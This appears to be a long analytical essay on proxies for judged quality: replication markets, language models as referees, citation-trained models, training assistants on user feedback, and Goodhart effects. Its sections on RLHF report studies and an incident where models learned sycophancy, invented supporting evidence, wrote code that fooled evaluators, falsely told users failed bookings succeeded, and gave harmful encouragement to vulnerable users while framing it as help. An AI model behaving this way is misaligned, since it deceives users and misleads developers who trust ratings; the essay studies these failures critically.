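Citations measure attention from researchers, which a wrong result may also get. Large replication projects, in which teams repeat published experiments, provide a separate standard.

Economists and psychologists have run prediction markets on replication projects before the results came in. Participants traded contracts that paid out if a particular study replicated, so the price served as a group estimate of the probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four sets of these markets, covering 103 findings. Prices were on the correct side of 50% for 73% of the findings and correlated with the outcomes at 0.58. Survey forecasts from similar experts correlated at 0.56. Experts can thus give a useful forecast without repeating the experiment, and most of the information in the prices was available before anyone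 traded.

The text of a paper also helps predict whether its findings will replicate. *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence* (Yang, Youyou and Uzzi, 2020) trained a model on the wording of psychology papers whose replication results were known. On other papers that had been put through replication, its accuracy ranged from 65% to 78%, about as good as the prediction markets. The model did better with the text than with the reported statistics, and the researchers found no sign that it relied on the journal, the topic or words such as "remarkable". However, it learned how unreliable research reads from fewer than a hundred papers, which is a small sample, and authors could change their wording without changing their experiments.

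In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared citations to papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than papers that replicated, which is surprising if experts can partly tell which results will fail. Only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

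A few famous papers can dominate an average citation count, so the figure of 153 is fragile. Yang and colleagues had found that papers that failed to replicate spread through the literature about as fast as those that replicated. Researchers also disagree about whether a failed replication reduces later citations. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, found little evidence that citations adjusted after 95 psychology replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that their citations declined by 14% on average. On either account, a high citation count is poor evidence that a result is sound. A dull result may also replicate perfectly and deserve little attention.

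### Language models as referees

A language model can write a referee's report in minutes, so its verdict is a quick signal of the reviewers' verdict. To test the model fairly, we need papers whose review outcomes were not yet known when its training data ended. We also need a way to tell whether it responds to a paper's quality or to surface features such as length, topic and the authors' reputation.

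In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) handle both problems better than most. They had GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, score 276 finance papers from 2024 conferences, then checked which ones appeared in the three leading finance journals within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear, after adjusting for length, number of authors, and the authors' universities and publication records. When asked directly whether each paper had been published, GPT-4o answered that it didn't know in 90% of cases.

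Its scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but its scores for originality and significance did not. Giving the model a guide that stressed importance didn't help, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern. Lu and colleagues conclude that such models can check whether research is correct but can't judge its importance. That may be too strong, because only 6.5% of the papers, about 18, were published in the three journals, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to judge originality. The correctness scores are also just the model's own ratings, and publication doesn't show that the results would replicate.

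Machine-learning conferences provide larger samples. An automated reviewer described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) predicted acceptance decisions with a balanced accuracy of 69% on papers from before its knowledge cutoff and 66% on papers from the year after. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of accepted papers that a model accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. The small drop after the cutoff suggests that the reviewer had memorized some outcomes but that its accuracy didn't depend on them. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one committee's decisions predicted the other's with a balanced accuracy of about 67%.

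Several groups have tested newer models on submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used 504 papers from 2026 and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 71% of the time. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones but missed finer distinctions. Two of them scored papers chosen for talks lower than human reviewers did, but this counts less against the models because the choice of talks at NeurIPS was quite arbitrary.

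A model can appear to agree with review scores by giving every paper a similar score, so *Review Arcade* (2026) includes a baseline that does this. The baseline's average error was 0.68, barely worse than the best model's 0.65, while human reviewers achieved 0.25. The reviews used for comparison are also changing. Lu and colleagues cite a detector's estimate that language models wrote the entire text of about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews. If that is roughly right, some of the apparent agreement with human reviewers is agreement between language models.

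Surface features remain a concern even when scores agree. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. The machine-written papers might have been better, or the reviewers might have preferred familiar prose. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models often contradict each other less than the NeurIPS committees did, but this consistency does not show that their decisions are better. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees could agree perfectly by counting references, and would then make the same mistakes every time. Because human committees are inconsistent, an unusual paper that one rejects still has a chance with the next.

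Models can also predict results rather than verdicts. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2025) showed models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, the original and one with altered findings. The models picked the original 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. The abstracts came from 2023, and a check found no sign that the models had memorised them. Accuracy fell when the models saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods described in the abstract. But the correct answer was always the published result, which a replication might overturn.

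### A model trained on citation comparisons

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. A model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and chooses one. It receives a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise. In tests, each pair appears twice with the order reversed, and the model must be right both times, so independent random guesses would score 25%. One of the larger models, with 30 billion parameters, improved on every test:

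| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, papers from after the base model's release | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

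The third row rules out the possibility that the model had read about these papers during its original training. The gains also persisted when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same computer scientist, and when they compared papers on similar topics. The model never sees the authors' names either, so reputation alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

The tests are easier than real decisions. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and at least 32 more. The ICLR pairs came from the top and bottom tenths of each year's papers, with a median difference of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The results are good evidence that a model can separate excellent papers from terrible ones using their abstracts, but they reveal little about how it would do on the borderline papers that committees struggle with. For the 2025 papers, the researchers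 counted citations in July 2026, when the oldest were about 19 months old. Papers that gain few citations at first and many later, like those Reia and Fontanari describe, would lose such a comparison.

The last row suggests that the model may have learned what attracts attention, since its skill at predicting citations carried over to online attention. Tong and colleagues themselves distinguish online attention from scientific quality. Matching papers on topic removes broad differences, but one of two similar papers can still have a more fashionable method or a more general claim. None of the tests measured whether results replicated, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's work gives no reason to assume that the preferred papers would replicate better. Tong and colleagues also used the model as a reward for generating research ideas, and judged the ideas with other language models rather than by carrying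 them out.

Other projects build surface features into their predictors or their targets. The citation predictor in *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) uses author reputation, venue prestige and topic popularity. This suits a library that wants to predict what its readers will request, but a funder who used it to find good work would be rewarding people for being well known. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can judge a paper's scientific value, but 29.5% of the "correct" score comes from citations, 15.3% from the journal and 10.1% from the size and international spread of the team. Adding authors from more countries would therefore raise a paper's score even if its text stayed the same. The papers date from 1996 to 2023, and some versions of the test let models consult citation databases, so a model can partly look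 up the answer.

Even without a database, models may recognise famous papers. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) predicted citation counts from two models' internal activity, which contained information that the titles alone didn't supply. This suggests that the models were familiar with the particular papers. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) measured how well 17 models remembered papers and found a correlation of only 0.15 with citations. The correlation was stronger for papers from 2024, which had almost no citations when the models were trained, so remembering citation counts can't fully explain it. Memory may decide few comparisons, but it can make a model appear good at judging old papers when it is only recalling how they fared.

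### Why a paper's fate is an awkward target

A paper's early reception affects its later reception, whereas a test score doesn't usually change what it measures. Acceptance at a leading conference brings readers, some of whom cite the paper, and those citations bring more readers. Download rankings had the same effect on unknown songs in the MusicLab experiment.

In the formula of Wang and colleagues, preferential attachment amplifies luck. If a paper with λ = 2 has ten more citations than expected when Φ reaches one half, because a well-known researcher happened to mention it, those ten become about 27 by the end of the paper's life. A model trained on final counts must either treat the luck as quality or leave it unexplained. Early citations would also predict later ones quite well even among papers of identical merit, so we can't infer from the strength of that correlation how much merit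 citations reflect.

The same problem affects early citations when they are used as a proxy for lasting influence. If a university promotes researchers for early citations, the researchers have a reason to seek citations by means other than doing better work. Experts could give a considered judgment less affected by citation counts if they reread a random sample of ten-year-old papers without seeing those counts, although they would probably recognise the famous papers.

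Language models may strengthen the feedback. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers, with identifying details hidden, and a limited number of citations to allocate. It reports that models from different companies favour the same papers. The experiment covered only one topic and gave the papers directly to the models, so the size of the effect on published research is unknown. But if many authors let such models choose their references, a paper the models favour will collect citations from people who never compared it with the alternatives, and later citation predictors will be trained on those counts.

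## Language models trained on user reactions

Tong and colleagues first trained a model to predict which papers people would cite, then used its predictions to train another model to propose research ideas. Developers train chat assistants in much the same way, except that the first model predicts how people will react to an answer. Training changes an assistant's answers in response to people's reactions, whereas a lecture stays the same whatever its viewers click on. Training can therefore produce whatever kind of answer people react to well, whether or not it is correct.

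### From a reaction to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. A developer trains it further on examples of good answers. Next, people pick the better of two answers to the same question, and a preference model learns from these choices to give the preferred answers higher scores, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, the language model answers new questions and the preference model scores its answers, most of which no person reads. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

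The preference model's score is often only one of several rewards. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines signals about whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written principles, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape how the assistant behaves.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, what a rater with limited time approves of, and the score that predicts that approval. If training exploits only a flaw in the score, people will notice that the answers are bad and reject them. But if it exploits a weakness of the raters, they will approve of bad answers, and the developer will think that the assistant has improved.

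A paid rater compares two answers to the same question, but a user with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons normally sees one answer and presses neither. A thumbs-up on an easy question and a thumbs-down on a hard one don't show which style of answer is better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) write in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that developers still want this feedback because it is free, fits their commercial interests, and could help an assistant suit each user. They also warn that an assistant usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, but a user's messages reveal a good deal about her, so training can produce answers tailored to her particular weaknesses.

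The conversation itself contains further signals. If a user asks for the same thing again in different words, the developer can label the first answer as a failure. If she thanks the assistant, the developer can count the answer as a success. If she edits a draft, the two versions form a comparison in which she preferred her own. Each of these signals is informative, but each misses something when she can't check the answer:

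| Signal | What it suggests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | Which one reads better | Errors in the more fluent answer |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Strong approval or annoyance | Mistakes she discovers after closing the chat |
| Edit | Which words she disliked | False statements she left alone |
| Repeated request | The first answer didn't satisfy her | Whether it was wrong or merely unwelcome |
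| Thanks | She thinks she has what she needed | Whether she is right, or just polite |

Suppose a user asks whether she can take two medicines together. The assistant wrongly says yes, and she thanks it and presses thumbs-up. If it had told her to ask a pharmacist, she might have rephrased the question and then given up in annoyance. All of these signals would favour the dangerous answer.

The same signals can reward *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. For example, a user who explains why she is right about a quarrel will probably enjoy hearing that she is, but the assistant has heard only her side.

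### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is more detailed and more cautious. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward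 signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, using invented numbers because OpenAI didn't publish its own, that the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At two fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

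OpenAI released the update after its offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good and a small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the offline tests it used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. The user test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it measured thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which are much the same reactions that the new reward relied on. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a flattering model will do well both in training and in the test.

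The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, however, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

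OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, to let some users try new models early and comment on them, and to give testers' impressions more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good. OpenAI had said in its first account that it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either account how it would measure that.

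Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?* that human feedback still plays a central role in training, although developers now often add training examples generated from written principles. They also write that most preference datasets record short-term preferences.

### Wrong answers that convince more people

The GPT-4o episode had no control group, but an experiment from the previous year did. Wen and colleagues compared language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Evaluators, who could see the passage, had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. The correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had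 ten minutes to read it and run their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each using a different preference model. One preference model was trained on judgments from people who had unlimited time to judge arguments about such questions. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a preference model. Evaluators in a pilot typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest official tests.

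| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares two wrong answers to the same question. After training with the first reward, evaluators made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the mistakes weren't due to less effort.

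The trained question-answering model's arguments for its wrong answers were more consistent and included more plausible invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model's code was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the program written after training passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators could easily see its mistake.

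When the researchers trained models on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. Giving the people who supply the training data more time may not be enough to fix it, since the preference model based on untimed judgments increased approved errors as much as the one based on Chatbot Arena.

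The experiment is two years old, and its models had only about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The evaluators had no help from other AI systems. Today's assistants make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, but people use them for harder work, where errors may be just as difficult to find.

### Learning which users to mislead

Williams and colleagues trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. They started with an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, which had already gone through safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained the model with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which can learn from single answers marked good or bad, then repeated the process with the updated model.

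The simulated users sought support with a personal problem, help with a booking, advice on a risky action or an opinion on politics. When all of them gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and disliked hearing about errors, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the personal conversations, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

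Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers also divided the simulated users in the personal conversations into two groups. One group approved of encouragement and the other of sound advice. Even when only 2% belonged to the first group, the assistant learned to recognise them and gave harmful advice almost exclusively to them. It could get better ratings this way, because sound advice for everybody would please only 98% of users, while advice tailored to the two groups would please all of them. A developer who read a hundred random conversations would find only about two harmful ones, and might find none.

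The attempted remedies worked unevenly:

- Mixing in data from ordinary safety training did little for the personal conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, the assistant stopped inventing confirmations, but it began to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The model that filtered the data was less likely to object to this.

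The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so reading it wouldn't reliably have exposed the problem.

These results show what such training can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The researchers invented the users' ratings, and they admit that one of the four settings was unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly because giving real people such advice would be unethical. They did find the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters.

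### Rating an answer after its consequences

In the booking task, the users rated the conversation too early. A traveller who receives a false confirmation is happy with it until she reaches the airport. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so they simulate them and show them to the evaluator before she rates the conversation.

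Their main example is a shopping assistant that can see the products' features when the customer can't. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and a particular model has a 20% chance of having it. She would rate the conversation 5 if she bought a suitable television, 1 if she bought an unsuitable one and 3 if she bought nothing. If the assistant assures her that the television is suitable, she buys it and gives an immediate rating of 5. If it says it doesn't know, she buys nothing and gives 3, so training on immediate ratings rewards the false assurance.

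With hindsight, the assurance earns 5 if the television turns out to be suitable and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected rating of

0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8,

and admitting ignorance wins. The immediate rating depends on what the customer believes, which the assistant can influence. The later rating depends on the simulated outcome, and the simulator doesn't see what the assistant told her about the product. The simulator needn't be perfect. In this example, it would have to put the chance of a suitable television above 50% before the false assurance won, and the assistant can't raise that estimate by exaggerating.

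In training, a larger language model played both the customer and the simulator. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual results got worse. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained assistants with 200 people, who were asked to shop for products with particular features. Participants rated the assistant right after their decision. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

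| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A negative benefit means a participant bought something unsuitable. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two assistants about equally good, although one left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

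This is a favourable case for hindsight, because the customer needs one listed feature and the product either has it or doesn't. If someone asks whether to leave her husband, a simulator would have to predict years of her life, and she might disagree with it about which outcome was better. The researchers also gave the participants their shopping requirements. Even so, the study supports the pattern Wen and colleagues found, and it does so with a different task and a measure of what happened to people afterwards.

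### How people rate flattery and harmful advice

Liang and colleagues' assistants mostly misled people about products, but other researchers have examined answers that mislead people about themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies in two studies, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations. In both, participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality. The researchers found no sign that traits such as gender, experience with AI or agreeableness changed the size of this effect, so the problem doesn't seem limited to a gullible minority. Sharma and colleagues cite the paper's finding that sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a damaged relationship.

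Sharma and colleagues looked for similar problems in real use. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, the company that makes the assistant Claude, and the team used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its conversations without reading them. They checked whether a conversation might lead a user to believe something false, to adopt the assistant's moral judgments in place of her own, or to let it make personal decisions that she would normally make herself. Claude sometimes agreed with users who believed government agents were following them, declared a user's partner "narcissistic", or wrote every message a user sent while courting someone.

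According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs, one in 2,100 a severe risk to moral judgment, and one in 6,000 a severe risk to personal decisions. Milder cases of each kind occurred in one conversation in 50 to 70.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers classified more than 500,000 others that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

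In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many said soon afterwards that they regretted it. One wrote "it wasn't me". Among the rated conversations, those with signs that the user had acted against their own values, or had adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, had far fewer thumbs-up than average. This agrees with Liang and colleagues' results, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classifier often recognised such cases by an expression of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are likely to rate it badly.

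Users who had come to believe something false usually showed no regret. They kept giving high ratings even when they seemed to have acted on their beliefs, for example by ending relationships. Some thanked Claude warmly, so a developer who counted thanks as success would have rewarded those conversations. Waiting for users to report the consequences wouldn't have helped while they still held the belief.

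Few users press the rating buttons, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. Some users may also have wanted the assistant to decide for them, and might still want that after thinking about it.

The researchers also tested whether a preference model would reward such answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit them, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answers that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for a high score barely changed the share of harmful answers. This result is more reassuring than the 2024 experiments and involved a much more recent model, but it also means that selecting answers this way doesn't protect users from the harm. The prompts were artificial, and the model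 used to judge the answers was inconsistent, sometimes treating identical advice differently because one version added that the user knew best.

### Where quick feedback agrees with careful assessment

Quick feedback still has value. It is plentiful and comes from the questions people really ask, which no set of test questions fully represents. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Early use and user feedback also helped the company recognise within days that the GPT-4o update was bad, which its offline tests had not shown. Severe cases like those Sharma and colleagues studied are rare, and many everyday requests let the user judge the result at once. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can see whether it is shorter and still says what she meant.

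Wen and colleagues measured how well limited-time judgments agree with a more careful standard. Before RLHF, their evaluators were right about 57% to 59% of the answers on passages and 69% of the programs. For programs, an evaluator's verdict had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness. By the rule of thumb for combining cheap signals with slow labels, that would save about 24% of the full checks needed to estimate how often a model's programs work. Two evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. If we averaged the verdicts of a very large panel, the correlation with correctness would therefore rise only to about

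0.49 / √0.63 ≈ 0.62,

because the evaluators share some of their mistakes. Ten minutes per program is also a lot more thought than most people give a thumbs-up.

The agreement depended on which model wrote the answers. After RLHF, evaluators were right about only 54% of the programs and 42% to 52% of the answers about passages. Liang and colleagues found a similar contrast among shoppers. Immediate ratings of the assistant trained with hindsight correlated significantly with how much people benefited, but immediate ratings of the other assistant did not. A developer who measured the agreement only before training would therefore overestimate how far she could trust the ratings afterwards.

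These studies don't compare thumbs-up ratings with experts' careful assessments of the same answers. A developer could do so by having doctors, lawyers and programmers check a random sample of the answers users liked, and repeating the check with every new version of the assistant.

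## What happens when a predicted judgment is optimised

A developer who compares users' ratings with experts' assessments before training learns how far to trust ratings of the old model's answers. Training then replaces those answers with higher-scoring ones, for which the comparison may not hold. The same problem arises whenever a system selects items by predicted score, because the selected items differ from most of those used to test the prediction. An item can score very high because it is very good or because the model overrates it, and selecting for high scores favours both kinds.

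### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose that the lecture site features one lecture a day, chosen from 1,000 new ones. Let V be a lecture's considered value, normally distributed and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The site's score is V + E, where the error E is independent of V and has the same distribution. The score looks like a good predictor on past data, since its errors average zero and its correlation with considered value is 0.71.

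The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the winning lecture has an expected score of √2 × 3.24, or about 4.58. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real. With averages of zero, it is

E[V | score = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

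The two variances are equal here, so on average half of the winner's score is error, and its expected value is 2.29. If the site could see V, it would pick the best of the thousand lectures, which has an expected value of 3.24.

Fitting the model to slow labels avoids part of this problem. The fit would halve every score and predict a value of 2.29 for the winner, which is right on average. But halving every score doesn't change which lecture wins, so the site still loses the difference between 2.29 and 3.24. The fit also has to hold beyond the range in which anyone has checked it, because the highest score among 200 randomly chosen lectures with slow labels would be about 3.9 on average, and the typical winner scores higher than that.

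*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law holds only weakly in this example. The score overstates the winner's value, but choosing from more lectures still gives a better winner. Whether the winner keeps improving as more lectures are added depends on the errors in the score.

### When stronger selection stops helping

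A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values are much more likely than in a normal distribution. Star ratings can't have heavy-tailed errors because they stop at five. A lecture's share count might have them, since one joke in an otherwise poor lecture can spread to millions of people.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results about items that score above a threshold t. Both assume that the error is independent of value and that value has a finite average.

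- Selection keeps working if the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit. The exact condition on the tail is that P(E > t + 1) / P(E > t) approaches zero as t grows, which is true of normal errors. The average value of the selected items then increases without limit as the threshold rises.
- Selection fails if the error's tail is heavy enough and much heavier than the tail of value. The error must be *subexponential*, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. In addition, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(E > t) must approach zero for some p greater than 1. The average value of the selected items then falls back to the average of all items, as if the site had chosen at random.

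To see the difference, keep V normal but suppose that errors are positive or negative with equal probability, and that the chance of an error larger than x in size is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The largest positive error among 1,000 lectures is then typically about 9, and among a million it is about 90. Hardly any lecture has a value above 5, so the winner is usually just the lecture with the largest error. The table gives the winner's expected value under both kinds of error, along with the result of picking a lecture at random from the top 5% of scores:

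| How the site chooses | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the top 5% | 1.46 | about 1.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.29 | about 0.5 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 3.44 | under 0.05 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a larger catalogue makes the featured lecture worse.

Light tails aren't enough if the error depends on value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is standard normal and the score is exactly right for very good and very bad lectures. For lectures with values between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of value, so the predictor looks unbiased, but the mediocre lectures get most of the extreme scores. The average value is 0.74 for lectures that score above 1, and only 0.34 for those that score above 3. Kwa and colleagues give the average at extreme thresholds as zero, but it should be 1,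 because a lecture worth 1 needs a smaller error to reach a given score than a lecture worth less. Their conclusion still holds, because the site won't find the outstanding lectures however high it sets the threshold.

Capping scores prevents heavy-tailed errors but can also hide real differences. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading system, which would have no incentive to seek enormous gains or avoid enormous losses if its reward were capped. Similarly, a lecture site that capped its scores would undervalue a lecture that changes a few students' lives.

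### Features the score leaves out

The scores discussed so far include everything that matters, with some error, but a score can also measure some of the things people value perfectly and omit the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this case with a feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the score, and the system maximises the sum of those two.

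Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and that diversity and well-being start at 7 each. If the system shifts resources evenly from the second pair to the first, the totals change as follows:

| | Start | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and engagement quality (the score) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Diversity and well-being | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Total value | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

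The early gains are real because the feed had given too little weight to revenue and engagement quality. After the midpoint, the system keeps sacrificing more of what the score omits for smaller gains in what it includes. A test during the first half would show the score and total value rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising an incomplete score can cause an arbitrarily large loss under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one quantity the score omits must be able to fall far enough to do serious harm. When both conditions hold, no incomplete score avoids the loss, though optimisation of a real feed may stop well before reaching it.

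A related mistake is to reward something that is only useful as a step towards what people want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for such a step can make it optimal for a system to stay at that step. For example, a revision site's system might get a small reward for each quiz a student completes and a large one when she passes her exam, after which she leaves. If the quiz rewards add up quickly enough, the system gets the most reward by keeping her revising.

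### Producers who learn what the score rewards

The lecturers also respond to the ranking. Once they know that sensational titles raise their scores, they write more of them. The builder's test data did not include the resulting error.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models producers who compete for recommendations by investing in quality and in tricks such as clickbait. Both increase engagement, but tricks require less investment and make the content worse for users. Users ignore any content that is worse for them than doing something else.

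Suppose, for example, that a user's benefit is 1 + quality − tricks, engagement is quality + tricks, and tricks cost producers nothing. Each producer adds tricks until the user's benefit is zero, since any more would drive her away. A lecture with a quality of 1 then has 2 units of tricks, and one with a quality of 3 has 4. Better lectures therefore contain more tricks, and every user is no better off than if she had stayed away. If, instead of optimising engagement, the site recommended at random any lecture that users would accept, producers would have no reason to invest in either quality or tricks, and each user would get a benefit of 1.

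Immorlica and colleagues prove under more general assumptions that quality and tricks rise together, and find the same pattern in Twitter data. They also prove that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations, and can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If tricks require more resources, the average quality that users see can fall. In the simple case, this happens because producers who have to put resources into tricks have less left for quality.

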